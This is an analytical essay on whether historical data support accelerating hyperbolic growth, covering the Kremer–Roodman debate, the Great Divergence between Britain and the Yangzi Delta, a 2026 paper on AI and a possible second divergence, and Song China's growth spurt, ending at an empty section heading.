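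The statistical case for acceleration before 1700 depends heavily on the difference between two guesses, a population of 4 million in 10,000 BC and 5 million in 5000 BC. If there were only 2 million people in 10,000 BC, growth over the next 5,000 years was four times as fast as the table shows. De Long mentions one estimate for 5000 BC that is about eight times as high as the others. With 40 million people at that date, growth would have slowed from 0.046% a year before then to 0.029% a year between then and year 1.

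Kremer argues that these errors are large only in proportion. Stone Age growth was certainly tiny, so even a badly wrong estimate can't be off by much in percentage points. That is right, and the estimates are good enough to show that growth was far slower than it is today. But the dispute about the farming era is over differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point, and errors of that size are quite likely.

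### Why fitting the whole period does not help

Adding the data since 1700 makes B clearly positive, but Garfinkel argues that this mainly shows that growth rose at some point and stayed high. His example is a series with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards.

In this example, the economy has size 1 until 1700 and grows by 2% a year from then to 2000. We can divide the years from 1000 to 2000 into 50-year intervals and fit the hyperbolic equation to the 20 growth rates by least squares. The best fit has a B of about 0.37, and its sum of squared errors is little more than half that of the best constant growth rate. Extrapolated from the economy's size in 2000, the fitted curve reaches infinity about 73 years later, even though the growth rate in this series changed only once and did not depend on the economy's size.

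Roodman replies that the example leaves out the pattern of the errors. The fitted curve is too high in all 14 intervals before 1700 and then too low in the next five. If the equation were right, the errors would not form such long runs. Kremer tested for such runs, unlike most people who fit these curves.

Statistical tests only partly support Kremer's view. In his weighted estimates of the exponent, the Durbin–Watson statistic is about 0.9. It would be about 2 if neighbouring errors were unrelated, and it falls towards 0 when they resemble each other. Kremer suggests that a break around 200 BC may explain the low value. He finds no break at 1800 in the full data, but can find one if he ends the data in 1960, before population growth began to slow. Roodman is right that a careful test could expose Garfinkel's invented series, but such tests gave mixed results when Kremer applied them to the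 real series.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano thinks regressions on growth rates are the wrong tool for data this noisy, and prefers to compare periods that are far apart. Suppose output grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700. If it had grown at the same pace for the previous 10,000 years, it would have risen by a factor of

5^(10,000 ÷ 1,700) ≈ 13,000

Kremer's population figures rise about 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and year 0, so growth must have been slower before year 0 than after it.

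This calculation is weak because it raises any error to a high power. Christiano also gives a version in which output only doubled between year 0 and 1500, which could be right if the usual figure for year 0 is too low. The earlier rise is then 2^(10,000 ÷ 1,500), or about 100-fold. Part of the drop from 13,000-fold comes from stopping in 1500 instead of 1700, but an error in the figure for year 0 matters a great deal. A 100-fold rise is not so far from 42-fold, given how little anyone knows about the population in 10,000 BC.

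The same sensitivity appears if only the population in year 1 changes and Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC and 1500 stay the same.

| People in year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Growth per year, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 212 million (25% more) | 0.040% | 0.046% |
| 255 million (50% more) | 0.042% | 0.034% |

An error of 50% would turn the acceleration into a slowdown. McEvedy and Jones also chose a low figure for a questionable reason. They set the population in year 1 about 100 million below that in year 1000, and defended this by saying that it fits better on the kind of rising curve everyone expected. Anyone who uses their figure to test the shape of the curve is partly testing their assumption.

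Christiano provisionally accepts that the data from year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but he thinks this removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. He estimates that changes within the period from 10,000 BC to 1500 make up about a third of the evidence that could distinguish a smooth curve from a series of eras. Growth after 1500 clearly accelerated over several centuries, as the smooth curve predicts.

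Garfinkel answers that a one-off transition lasting a few hundred years would also produce a gradual rise after 1500. He doesn't trust the exact shape of the curve after 1500 either, since even estimates made in the 1970s of China's population in that decade differed by up to 15%. He seems right that the later data can't decide the question alone, since the gradual rise counts only against a sudden jump.

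### Weighting by years or by doublings

Garfinkel and Christiano also disagree about how much each period of history should count. Garfinkel's regressions weight growth rates equally or by the number of years they cover. Christiano counts in doublings and would check whether growth had risen a few doublings later.

The choice greatly changes which periods matter. These shares come from Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 1990.

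| Period | Share of years | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 42% | 3% |
| 5000 BC to year 1 | 42% | 49% |
| Year 1 to 1700 | 14% | 18% |
| 1700–1990 | 2% | 30% |

Counting in doublings does not clearly favour the smooth curve. It removes most of the weight from the years before 5000 BC, which supplied the evidence for a positive B in Garfinkel's weighted regression. It also gives more weight to the recent slowdown, because by Roodman's figures world output doubled about three times between 1960 and 2019.

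### Counting charcoal and bones

Archaeologists have a measure of population that doesn't depend on the atlas. People leave behind charcoal, bones and other remains, and laboratories can date these by how much of their radioactive carbon has decayed. If twice as many people leave twice as many remains, the number of dated finds from each period shows how the population changed.

Older remains are more likely to have disappeared, so counts of surviving remains make population growth look faster than it was. Suppose any buried hearth has a 1% chance of being destroyed each century. A population of constant size would then seem to grow by about 1% a century, or 0.01% a year. That is more than a quarter of the 0.037% annual growth in Kremer's figures for the period before year 1. Researchers correct for these losses, but they have to estimate how fast remains disappear.

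Changes in how people live are harder to correct for. A settled village may leave more charcoal per person than a hunting band, so the counts could jump when farming begins even if the population doesn't. This is Christiano's main reason for distrusting the method, and the periods that matter here are those when people changed how they lived.

Most of the graphs that Garfinkel examined show a large, concentrated burst of growth in each region, followed by a flat or falling population. The researchers often attribute the burst to the start of intensive farming. Average growth over the few thousand years around a burst was about equal to the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. This pattern fits poorly with a steady rise in growth rates throughout the farming era.

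The evidence is weaker than it may seem, because Garfinkel read the growth rates from published graphs and summary figures and did no statistical analysis. Christiano argues that a smooth process with random shocks also produces bursts and plateaus, and that researchers may be dating "intensive farming" by when population began to rise. Garfinkel admits this is possible, and thinks there is about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question.

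Another problem is that the graphs show individual regions, while Kremer's model predicts acceleration for the whole set of people who can share ideas. If farming reached different regions in different millennia, each region could show one burst while the world total rose fairly smoothly. The graphs are therefore probably better evidence against smooth growth within regions than against a hyperbolic trend for the world.

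### A newer fit with a break around 1700

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, returns to von Foerster's curve with population data up to 2023. Yakovenko, a physicist, finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BC, a slow acceleration from then until about 1700, and a fast hyperbolic phase only after that. The fitted equation for the whole period before 1700 is

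growth rate = (1 ÷ 2,800) × (1 + population ÷ 390 million)

On the fitted curve, growth is close to 0.036% a year (1 ÷ 2,800) when there are few people, and twice that when the population reaches 390 million, in 1191. If nothing else had changed, there would be about 800 million people today, and the curve would reach infinity in 3130.

After 1700 the data follow the same kind of equation with different constants. The two fitted curves cross in 1693, where the growth rate jumps from about 0.09% to 0.39% a year. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The crossing point depends on the fits and doesn't date a particular event.

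This result partly supports each of the two main views. Size has some effect on growth before 1700, as Kremer's theory requires, but the relationship changes abruptly afterwards, as it would in a one-off transition. A forecaster who used only the pre-1700 curve would have missed modern growth almost entirely.

However, the new fit isn't independent of the old data, because its figures before 1800 come from a database called HYDE, which also draws on the atlas. Yakovenko fits the broad shape of the series and ignores smaller fluctuations, so the result doesn't show whether a single curve with random shocks could produce the same break. The early growth rate of 0.036% is also about eight times the rate in Kremer's table for 10,000 to 5000 BC. So although the two series share a source, they disagree most about the interval on which Garfinkel's weighted result depends.

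### An argument that needs no old data

One conclusion about the distant past doesn't require any of these estimates. In *Divergence, Big Time*, Pritchett (1997) studied how far rich and poor countries had moved apart since 1870. Many poor countries have no income figures for that date, so Pritchett asked how poor they could possibly have been. People who can't buy enough food die, so average income can't stay below a certain floor for long.

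In an earlier article published by the IMF (1996), Pritchett describes five ways of estimating the floor: the lowest incomes on record for 1960–90, national poverty lines, the cost of adequate nutrition, the link between income and death rates, and historical estimates. Together they suggested about $250 a year, adjusted for purchasing power.

Benjamin Jones uses the starvation level, the lowest income a person can survive on, to show that growth must have accelerated. American income per person is now about 100 times that level. At 2% growth a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 233 years. If American incomes had always grown at that rate, people before about 1790 would have been too poor to live.

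The floor also limits how fast incomes could have grown earlier. At 1.7% a year since 1820, American incomes have risen about 30-fold, so in 1820 they were between three and four times the floor. Even if people 10,000 years earlier lived at the floor, income per person could have grown by only about 0.012% a year on average between then and 1820, less than a hundredth of the modern rate. Halving the estimate of the floor raises the limit to only about 0.02%.

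A similar calculation works for population. If population had grown at 1% a year to reach today's 8 billion, there would have been only about 8,000 people some 1,400 years ago, when there were certainly many millions. Both parts of total output, population and average income, must therefore have grown far more slowly in the past.

This is the strongest result from the distant past, and it rules out the idea that modern growth rates are historically normal. But it limits only the average growth rate. A society could have grown richer for three centuries and lost all its gains in the fourth. Growth could also have risen slowly for thousands of years or stayed at zero until the eighteenth century. Jones accepts that the acceleration could have been smooth or sudden.

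We also can't tell from the floor how many times faster growth became, which matters to the argument that it could rise tenfold again. Davidson proposes using only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, so that nobody can pick an arbitrarily low starting figure. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.071% a year for five doublings before year 1. If output grew at the same rate, the later rise to 3% was about fortyfold, but this estimate again depends on the atlas.

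### What the old figures can separate

The evidence is enough to reject constant growth throughout history. It also casts doubt on Kremer's strict version, with growth proportional to population, for the farming era. It can't distinguish a B of zero from a B of about 0.4. If B was zero before 1700, there was no long acceleration to extrapolate, whereas with a B of about 0.4, growth would eventually have exploded even without an industrial revolution, though perhaps much later.

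Roodman's standard error of 0.05 for B can hide this problem, because it measures how closely the equation fits his series and doesn't account for errors in the series itself. His forecast of 2047 is therefore less certain than its margin of 16 years suggests, even if one accepts the equation.

People who agree about how bad the data are still draw different conclusions from them. Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect an explosion than others had supposed. Christiano had only ever concluded "maybe, maybe not" from history, so poor data hardly change his view. He still thinks "maybe, maybe not" is a big step away from assuming the future will resemble the recent past. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

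Christiano is right that uncertainty about the farming era doesn't make steady growth the default. But forecasters need some other reason to give the smooth curve much more weight than its rivals, such as Kremer's theory that more people produce more ideas or his comparison of isolated regions. To favour a one-off transition, they likewise need evidence about what changed and where. Historians have much better records for some individual countries than for the whole world in the last few centuries before 1800, so comparing those countries is a more promising test than fitting another curve to world totals.

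## Why industrial growth began in Britain and not in China

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel points out that Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions, while Chinese technology hardly advanced. Yet China had something like 30 times as many people. If more people have more ideas, and more ideas make growth faster, China should have produced about 30 inventions for every British one, and industrial growth should have begun there. He thinks Britain's lead fits a one-off transition, which started in one place and then spread, better than a long acceleration driven by scale.

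This counts less against Kremer's theory, which doesn't apply to individual countries that share ideas and implies only that growth will take off somewhere in the Old World. But where growth took off is still evidence about why. If Britain took off because of a rare combination of local conditions, we can learn little from the Industrial Revolution about what a bigger world economy will do next. Scale looks more important if several regions were getting close to taking off and Britain happened to be first.

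### When Europe pulled ahead

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the gap in income and productivity that opened between north-west Europe and Asia. For much of the twentieth century, many historians thought the gap had been opening since the late Middle Ages. On this view, Europe gradually improved its institutions and built up capital while Asia stagnated, and the Industrial Revolution only sped up the process.

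In *The Great Divergence* (2000), which gave the gap its name, Pomeranz argued that it opened much later. He compared England and Holland with the Yangzi Delta, the rich and crowded region around the mouth of the Yangzi, and claimed that the Delta was still just as developed in 1800. All three had busy markets and a lot of handicraft industry, and were short of land. Historians had usually asked why China didn't turn out like England, but Pomeranz also asked why England didn't turn out like the Delta, which was prosperous and commercial but never industrialised on its own.

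Pomeranz and the like-minded historians of the "California School" made claims about quantities with little systematic data. Other researchers have since supplied more, and both sides have had to revise their claims. Goldstone, in *Great Divergence and Great Convergence in a Global Perspective*, concludes that neither side has won. Contrary to the older view, Europe was not clearly ahead in weapons, trade or science in the 1500s, but it is also doubtful that the richest parts of China kept up until 1800. Pomeranz now accepts a date between 1700 and 1750 for the divergence, according to Broadberry, Guan and Li (2017), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*.

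### How to estimate GDP before anyone measured it

The new dates come from historical national accounts, estimates of past GDP built from archival records such as tax rolls, farm accounts and customs books. Enough records survive for Britain and Holland that researchers can estimate each industry's output separately and add up the results.

Italy and Spain have fewer records, so researchers use a short cut. They first estimate how much food people ate, from population, wages and food prices. Food consumption rises more slowly than income. If each 1% of extra income raises it by 0.2%, for example, people who become 10% richer eat about 2% more. Adjusting for food imports and exports gives farm output. The share of people living in towns then serves as a rough measure of the rest of the economy:

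total output = farm output ÷ (1 − non-farm share)

If the non-farm share rises from 20% to 25%, total output rises from 1.25 to 1.33 times farm output, an increase of about 7%. The method assumes that wages are a good guide to incomes and towns a good guide to industry, although researchers usually make some allowance for rural industry.

Chinese wage records from before the nineteenth century are too patchy to use for estimating economic output, so Broadberry, Guan and Li multiplied the area of farmland by the yield per unit of land, then added estimates for services and for industries such as iron and salt. Their figures come from official histories, private scholars and local gazetteers, a kind of encyclopaedia of a province or county.

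These sources have known faults. Early in the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), the emperor had officials register land and people, and then fixed the amount of tax. Later official figures therefore did not reflect real changes, and historians have to correct them using other sources. The standard unit of land also varied between regions. Dwight Perkins, who did much of the early work on Chinese farming, estimated that the population figures could be off by about 10% in either direction for 1393 and 6% for the mid-nineteenth century.

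The historians Kent Deng and Patrick O'Brien doubt that the Chinese records can support estimates of this kind at all. Broadberry and colleagues reply that historians who avoid numbers also have to assume that the surviving records are representative. That is fair, but it doesn't make the numbers accurate. The estimates are probably good enough to show changes over a century or more, but much less reliable for a single decade.

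### The Yangzi Delta falls as Britain rises

*Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) gives the fullest comparison so far. In its figures, incomes in the Yangzi Delta around 1400 were level with those in Italy, then the richest part of Europe. The Netherlands moved ahead in the early seventeenth century, but the Delta had nearly caught up by its end. Britain overtook the Delta only at the very end of that century. Over the next 150 years or so, incomes in the Delta fell while British incomes rose.

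To find out why, Broadberry and Zhai split the growth of output per person into the part due to changes in inputs per person and the remainder, which is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Between the 1690s and the 1830s, British farmland per person fell by 0.52% a year, while days worked, schooling and capital per person all rose slightly. Weighted by their importance in production, these changes add up to only 0.03% a year. Output per person grew by 0.34% a year, which leaves 0.31% for TFP.

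| Place and period | Output per person, growth per year | TFP, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1640s–1690s | 0.88% | 0.49% |
| Britain, 1690s–1830s | 0.34% | 0.31% |
| Britain, 1830s–1860s | 1.11% | 0.36% |
| Yangzi Delta, 1400s–1620s | −0.14% | −0.25% |
| Yangzi Delta, 1620s–1690s | 0.33% | 0.11% |
| Yangzi Delta, 1690s–1840s | −0.23% | −0.13% |

The Delta's one good period coincided with a civil war and a change of dynasty, which killed about a quarter of China's people and left the survivors with more land each. As the population recovered, it grew faster than the amount of farmland.

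If Britain and the Delta were equally rich in the 1690s, these rates imply that Britain was about 2.2 times as rich by the 1830s. About 60% of the gap comes from British growth and 40% from the Delta's decline. A separate study found a similar gap between the Delta and the Netherlands in the 1820s, when incomes in the Delta were about half the Dutch level.

Parity until 1800, Pomeranz's original date, also looks unlikely given these rates. Britain gained on the Delta by about 0.57% a year after the 1690s, so for the two to have been level in 1800, the Delta would have to have been about 75% richer than Britain in 1700. The relative figures would have to be very wrong for that to be true. A 20% error in them would move the date by only 30 or 40 years.

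The TFP figures for China are less certain than those for income. Because there are no records of schooling, Broadberry and Zhai used the number of book titles as a measure of education, and they assumed that capital grew at the same rate as output. The number of titles rose quickly under the Ming, so this method implies a large increase in education. Output did not rise to match, so estimated TFP fell. If education per person had stayed constant instead, the Delta's TFP would have fallen by only about 0.05% a year between the 1400s and the 1620s. The later decline would hardly change, at 0.12% a year. The evidence that Britain and the Delta moved in opposite directions is therefore fairly good from the 1690s and weak before then.

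Total factor productivity can fall without people losing technical knowledge. There is evidence that China's regional grain markets became less connected in this period, which would have wasted resources. The share of Chinese men working in farming stayed about the same from 1734 to 1898. In England, farming's share of workers fell from 58% in 1500 to 39% in 1700 and 32% in 1800, as people moved into more productive work.

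Broadberry and Zhai think the earlier historians were partly right about Europe's long rise. Incomes rose in much of Europe after the Black Death, but only Britain and the Netherlands kept those gains when their populations recovered. Elsewhere in Europe, incomes had no upward trend between 1300 and 1800.

### Why the choice of region changes the date

The Yangzi Delta had about 20 million people in 1600, roughly as many as France, while China as a whole had about 160 million. Incomes in the Delta were perhaps 50% to 75% above the Chinese average. China as a whole was already poorer than Italy by 1300, and Britain had caught up with it by 1400. If we compare individual European countries with the Delta instead, the divergence moves to about 1700.

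Comparing areas of similar size seems better, and it gives a similar date for the divergence whether the areas are large or small. In a preface written about twenty years after his book, Pomeranz notes that China's average income in 1700 was probably close to Europe's, though below that of much of western Europe. The choice of areas also affects comparisons within Asia. Japan, with 17 million people in 1600, overtook China as a whole during the eighteenth century but overtook the Yangzi Delta only after 1868.

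Data for the rest of Asia are much thinner. Estimates for India are ten years apart from 1800 onward, and fifty years apart between 1600 and 1800. Most of the information comes from a single 1595 survey of the Mughal empire and from the records of European trading companies and British rule. For Japan before 1868, there are estimates for only a handful of dates. The Indian figures suggest that incomes fell through the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but they could miss a thirty-year boom between two estimates. They are also averages for a very large area, and could hide a region as far above the average as the Yangzi Delta was in China. Some historians have argued that parts of India and Japan were as developed as Europe in the late eighteenth century, and these figures can't confirm or refute this.

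### Coal and colonies

Pomeranz's explanation starts from the shortage of land. Before industry, food, fuel, cloth and building materials nearly all came from the soil, so a crowded region eventually ran short of all of them. Britain escaped this shortage by burning coal instead of firewood and by importing sugar and cotton that enslaved people grew in the Americas. Pomeranz calls the land that Britain would have needed to replace such goods "ghost acres". The Yangzi Delta had no such colonies. China had plenty of coal, but the statistician Shalizi notes in a review of the book that the coal was too far from the Delta to be worth transporting.

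The national accounts offer some support for this. British farmland per person roughly halved between the 1690s and the 1830s, a bigger fall than the Delta's 40% or so. British incomes still rose, so something must have made up for the scarcer land.

The main objection to explaining Britain's lead by coal and American cotton is that Britain was pulling ahead from about 1700, before either had a large effect on the economy. Broadberry and colleagues conclude that the two can't be the whole explanation. England also grew nearly all its own grain until well into the nineteenth century.

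Pomeranz answers that there were two divergences. The first, in income levels, came in the 1700s, mostly because Chinese incomes fell. The second, more important one was the start of sustained growth, which he dates to after 1800. He cites Goldstone's finding that almost all of Britain's growth in income per person between 1270 and 1800 came in two spurts, in the late 1300s and the late 1600s, both when the population was falling. Without coal and imports, he argues, the faster population growth that followed could have pushed British incomes down again. This counterfactual is plausible, but it can't be tested directly.

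On this explanation, Britain's take-off was largely luck. Pomeranz describes it as late and contingent, and if Britain's geology had been different or there had been no Americas, its economy might have remained like the Yangzi Delta's.

### High wages and cheap energy

Robert Allen also considers coal a major cause, but for a different reason. As Garfinkel summarizes his argument, growing trade, especially in textiles, made British wages unusually high, which gave employers a strong reason to replace workers with machines. Coal made the machines cheap to run. A few other countries had reached similar wages at other times, but without such cheap energy.

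The steam engine is Allen's best evidence. The first engines wasted so much fuel that they made economic sense for almost nothing except pumping water out of British mines, so a Chinese inventor with the same idea would have had few customers. British mines were a big enough market to make improvements worthwhile, and engineers eventually made engines efficient enough to use almost anywhere.

It is less clear that people at the time were trying to save labour. Pomeranz notes that as late as 1720, an English patent application was at a disadvantage if the invention would reduce the demand for workers. High wages are also a weaker reason to mechanise if the workers who earn them produce more. A worker who costs twice as much and makes twice as much is no more expensive per unit of output. Prices also explain which inventions were profitable better than they explain why so many people could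 make them.

Allen gives chance a smaller role than Pomeranz does. The location of the coal was luck, but once a country had both high wages and cheap coal, somebody was fairly likely to develop the machines. Nobody knows how long it would have taken for the two to occur together elsewhere if they had not in Britain.

### A culture of useful knowledge

The economic historian Joel Mokyr puts more weight on the supply of inventions. He argues that scientists and skilled craftsmen in Britain learned from one another, which produced a growing stock of useful knowledge.

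Broadberry and Zhai give two kinds of evidence for this. The number of famous British scientists began to rise strongly in the early seventeenth century and from then on grew faster than the number in China. Britain also trained many craftsmen. In the eighteenth century, between 9% and 12% of teenage boys in England began an apprenticeship for which their families paid a fee, and outside farming the share was 15% to 22%.

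The lists of scientists for the two countries come from different reference works, so only their trends are comparable. Historians may also have looked harder for great scientists in the country that went on to industrialise.

Pomeranz doubts that European science was essential to the first Industrial Revolution, because people had built crude steam engines long before it. He adds that Mokyr's explanation conflicts with his own only if European inventors could have overcome any shortage of resources, which nobody can test.

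In a related explanation, the economist Justin Yifu Lin argues that China led the world while inventions came mostly from practical experience, but fell behind because it never switched to inventing through science and planned experiments. A large population is a great advantage when inventions come from millions of farmers and artisans noticing what works, but matters less when they come from a small group with special training. If Lin is right, Kremer's link between population and ideas could have held for thousands of years and then stopped predicting who would lead.

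Mokyr's account traces the take-off to a culture of systematically collecting and testing useful knowledge. Once enough people were doing this, sustained growth would probably have followed eventually. It is much harder to call it likely that such a culture would appear in one corner of Europe, so how far the account makes the take-off an accident depends on where the culture came from.

### A divided continent

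Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world, traces the cause further back, to the fall of Rome. No empire ever reunited Europe afterwards, whereas China was usually one state. A commenter on Garfinkel's work who favours this explanation argues that European states tried many political and economic arrangements, and that competition pushed them to adopt the better ones. Earlier booms in Rome, the Islamic caliphate and China mostly followed political unification, so Europe's situation around 1700 was unusual.

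Fragmentation may also have affected the kind of technology people used. Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong suggest that frequent wars drove European manufacturers behind city walls. Labour was more expensive in cities and borrowing was cheaper, so manufacturers there had more reason to use machines. Lin similarly blames China's failure to develop modern science partly on its political and ideological unity.

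The strongest evidence for this view is that Europe had long been far more politically divided than China. The main problem is that Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before industrial growth began, and most of it had no rising trend in income between 1300 and 1800. Fragmentation alone can't explain why growth began around 1700, or why it began in Britain rather than in Germany or Italy, which were more divided.

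Of the four explanations, this one makes a European take-off look most likely, because dozens of competing states had many chances to find something that worked. On this explanation, the accident happened much earlier, when every attempt to rebuild the Roman Empire after its fall failed.

These explanations are compatible with one another, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour any of them. But the date of about 1700 counts against any explanation that relies only on long-standing differences in religion, climate or property rights, because those differences should have had an effect much sooner.

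### Are a few centuries just noise?

Christiano thinks all this matters little for the long-run curve. He argues that random variation of about 500 years is normal on a scale of thousands of years, so it isn't surprising that one region got that far ahead of another. If Britain hadn't industrialised, China or somewhere else might well have done so within 500 years, or within the 500 after that. Historians can find detailed causes for Britain's lead, but it can still count as noise in the model.

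This works as a defence of the model because growth takes off thousands of years earlier or later in some of Roodman's simulated histories than in others. The model therefore never implied that growth had to take off in the eighteenth century, let alone in Britain.

Christiano also suspects that China was not far behind, but here the evidence is against him. He points to China's very fast population growth in the eighteenth century as a possible sign of acceleration. By Broadberry and Zhai's figures, the population nearly tripled between the 1690s and the 1840s, while output per person fell by more than a third. Garfinkel attributes much of the population growth to maize and potatoes from the Americas. He also cites estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840.

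Total output is a better test of the hyperbolic curve. In China, it grew by 0.35% a year between the 1400s and the 1620s and by 0.40% a year between the 1690s and the 1840s. The economy was on average more than twice as large in the second period, so with Roodman's scale effect of 0.55, growth should have risen to about 0.55% a year. The figures are too rough to rule out such an increase, and a model of the whole world doesn't have to fit each country. But they show no sign that China was approaching a take-off of its own. In Britain, total output grew by 0.50% a year from the 1450s to the 1640s, then by 0.84%, 1.08% and 2.28% a year in the next three periods.

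In models of this kind, Christiano says, the noise is roughly as large as the time the economy takes to double. Doubling took several centuries before industrialization and takes about 23 years now, so the same degree of luck could move the next acceleration by a few decades. He accepts that the true range is wider, because the model treats each doubling as independent, while in reality a slow doubling is more likely to follow another slow one.

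So the reply protects the curve, at the cost of making it silent about what set off growth in Britain.

### A second Great Divergence

People also use this history to ask which countries will gain most from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second divergence if it proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. The paper compares countries on investment, performance and use, but doesn't forecast a second divergence.

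| Measure | Leader | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2024 | United States, $109 billion | China, $9 billion |
| Private AI investment, 2013–24 | United States, over $470 billion | European Union, about $50 billion |
| Share of AI computing capacity, May 2025 | United States, about 74% | All other countries, about 26% |
| Share of generative AI use, 2024 | Middle-income countries, 50% | Low-income countries, under 1% |

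Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. China's government was expected to spend another $56 billion on AI in 2025, and the computing figures come from a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. AI models differ much less in quality. Seven countries had a model among the best 200, and Israel, the furthest behind, trailed the United States by only 11 months. The paper also promotes the administration's policies, which is a reason to stress American leadership.

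The paper described in Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) mostly compares the United States with China and Europe, although Nextgov describes the paper's main subject as the gap between rich and developing countries. The paper deals only briefly with the poorest countries, even though they have the least electricity, internet access and computing capacity, and so are perhaps the most likely to fall behind.

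The first divergence was slow by the standards of these forecasts. At the growth rates after the 1690s, British incomes took about 120 years to double relative to the Yangzi Delta's. If AI added 1.5 percentage points a year to American growth and nothing to growth elsewhere, American incomes would double relative to the rest of the world's in about 46 years. Assuming no added growth elsewhere is extreme, because other countries can buy or copy much of the technology.

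The Council of Economic Advisers excludes AI that could do every human task, citing Hanson's estimate that the economy would then grow by 45% a year. In that case, where growth began would matter a great deal. Britain's economy was so small that its early growth hardly affected the world total. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so growth of 30% a year there alone would add about 7 percentage points to world growth in the first year.

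## Growth spurts that ended, from Song China to the Dutch Republic

Forecasters who compare AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions are using a reference class of two successes, much as historians start from a success when they ask why Britain took off. Both revolutions are famous because faster growth lasted, so the class leaves out every society that grew quickly for a while and then stopped. Forecasters therefore can't use it to estimate how often a growth spurt lasts.

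*Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* (Goldstone 2015) describes a related mistake. A historian who knows the outcome looks for some earlier difference between Europe and Asia, then builds a story in which that difference led to the outcome. In one story, Europe's rival states pushed one another to innovate. But if growth had begun in China, the same historian could have blamed Europe's failure on its ruinous wars and credited China's success to peace, low taxes and a huge single market. South and southeast Asia also had rival states that fought for centuries, but no take-off followed. Cases like these can be used to test the story, but a reference class chosen by outcome leaves them out.

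### Growth was common and lasting growth was rare

*Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (Goldstone 2002) argues that many pre-industrial societies had growth spurts, or efflorescences, in which population, living standards, towns and technology all advanced for a long time. This contradicts the usual picture of stagnation interrupted by crises. Goldstone's examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), but none of these growth spurts led to an industrial economy.

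On this account, Britain was unusual because its growth was based on engines that turned fossil fuel into motion, experimenters who worked on practical problems of production, and many craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood basic mechanics. Goldstone thinks this combination was unlikely to have developed anywhere else.

According to the later article, a longer list of conditions apparently had to come together at once, including rules that let inventors profit and a wide understanding of air pressure. The warning about reasoning backwards applies here too, because with only one success, almost any feature of eighteenth-century Britain can look necessary. The claim that spurts were common is easier to check, and it lets forecasters ask how often faster growth lasted instead of counting how often growth jumped.

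### Song China

The Song dynasty took power in 960 and ruled most of China from Kaifeng, in the north, until 1127. The table uses the revised national accounts of Broadberry and colleagues, with index numbers converted to population counts and 1990 dollars.

| Year | Population | Total output (1840 = 100) | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 37 million | 12.5 | $830 |
| 1020 | 49 million | 20.4 | $1,020 |
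| 1080 | 94 million | 33.2 | $870 |
| 1120 | 125 million | 37.0 | $730 |
| 1400 | 72 million | 22.2 | $770 |
| 1500 | 117 million | 37.4 | $790 |

Between 980 and 1020, China's total output grew by about 1.2% a year and its income per person by 0.5%. During Britain's take-off, from the 1690s to the 1830s, the averages were 1.1% and 0.3%. China's growth was slightly faster, and someone who saw only these figures would have had no reason to expect less later growth in China than in Britain.

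Better techniques were part of the reason. Farmers adopted seed drills, weeding rakes and a quick-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and rice yields rose by about 18%. Shipyards built ocean-going junks larger and more seaworthy than any European ship, and potters exported porcelain in large quantities. Broadberry and Zhai find that total factor productivity (TFP) grew from the 980s to the 1120s. The growth was small, but they find only one other period of TFP growth in China before 1840, during the change of dynasty in the seventeenth century.

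These figures are rough. Broadberry and colleagues, in their original accounts, put the likely error in Song output at 5% to 15% either way, so a 23% rise in income is probably real but its size is uncertain. Solar (2021), in *China's GDP*, found a serious fault in those accounts. They implied that the government accounted for more than 35% of output in the early 1400s, which the revised accounts correct. Solar's own figures still show a peak under the Song, with incomes of about $900 in 1020 and $730 in 1090, so the evidence for a spurt doesn't depend on who is right.

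### How much iron did Song China make?

Iron production is the main reason some historians call the Song period an early industrial revolution. Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China* gives the popular figure of about 125,000 tons in 1078, six times the output in 800. The historian Robert Hartwell argued for figures of this size, going as high as 150,000 tons. Broadberry and colleagues use an estimate of 13,500 tons.

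The two sides interpret the same kind of government records differently. Hartwell often seems to have multiplied the government's iron quotas by ten, assuming they covered a tenth of production. The lower estimate adds up the iron the government bought or used for coins, a method that could easily miss what smiths sold to farmers and builders. Hartwell's estimate comes to about 1.6 kg of iron per person a year, and the lower one to about 140 grams. Wagner (2001), in *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China*, considers Hartwell's method badly flawed but finds a total of 125,000 tons believable, so production is still uncertain by a factor of about ten.

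It matters less for growth than one might expect. Metals and mining made up only about 2% of Chinese output in 1840, and most of that was salt. Even the sixfold rise is only 0.65% a year over 278 years, slower than China's population grew between 980 and 1120.

Song ironmaking is more interesting for its techniques than for its output. Ironmasters used water power to blow air into their furnaces and began to replace charcoal with coal and coke. Coke smelting was common in northern China about seven hundred years before Abraham Darby reinvented it in Shropshire.

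Bannister (2015), in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Energy*, divides the English Industrial Revolution into two changes in energy use. In the first, people burned coal instead of wood for heat, and in the second, steam engines replaced muscle. Bannister thinks the switch to coal probably happened several times, including in the Song iron industry, but that steam engines first replaced muscle in England. Coal could relieve a shortage of firewood in Song China, but people and animals still did most of the work, and farmland had to feed them.

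### How the Song spurt ended

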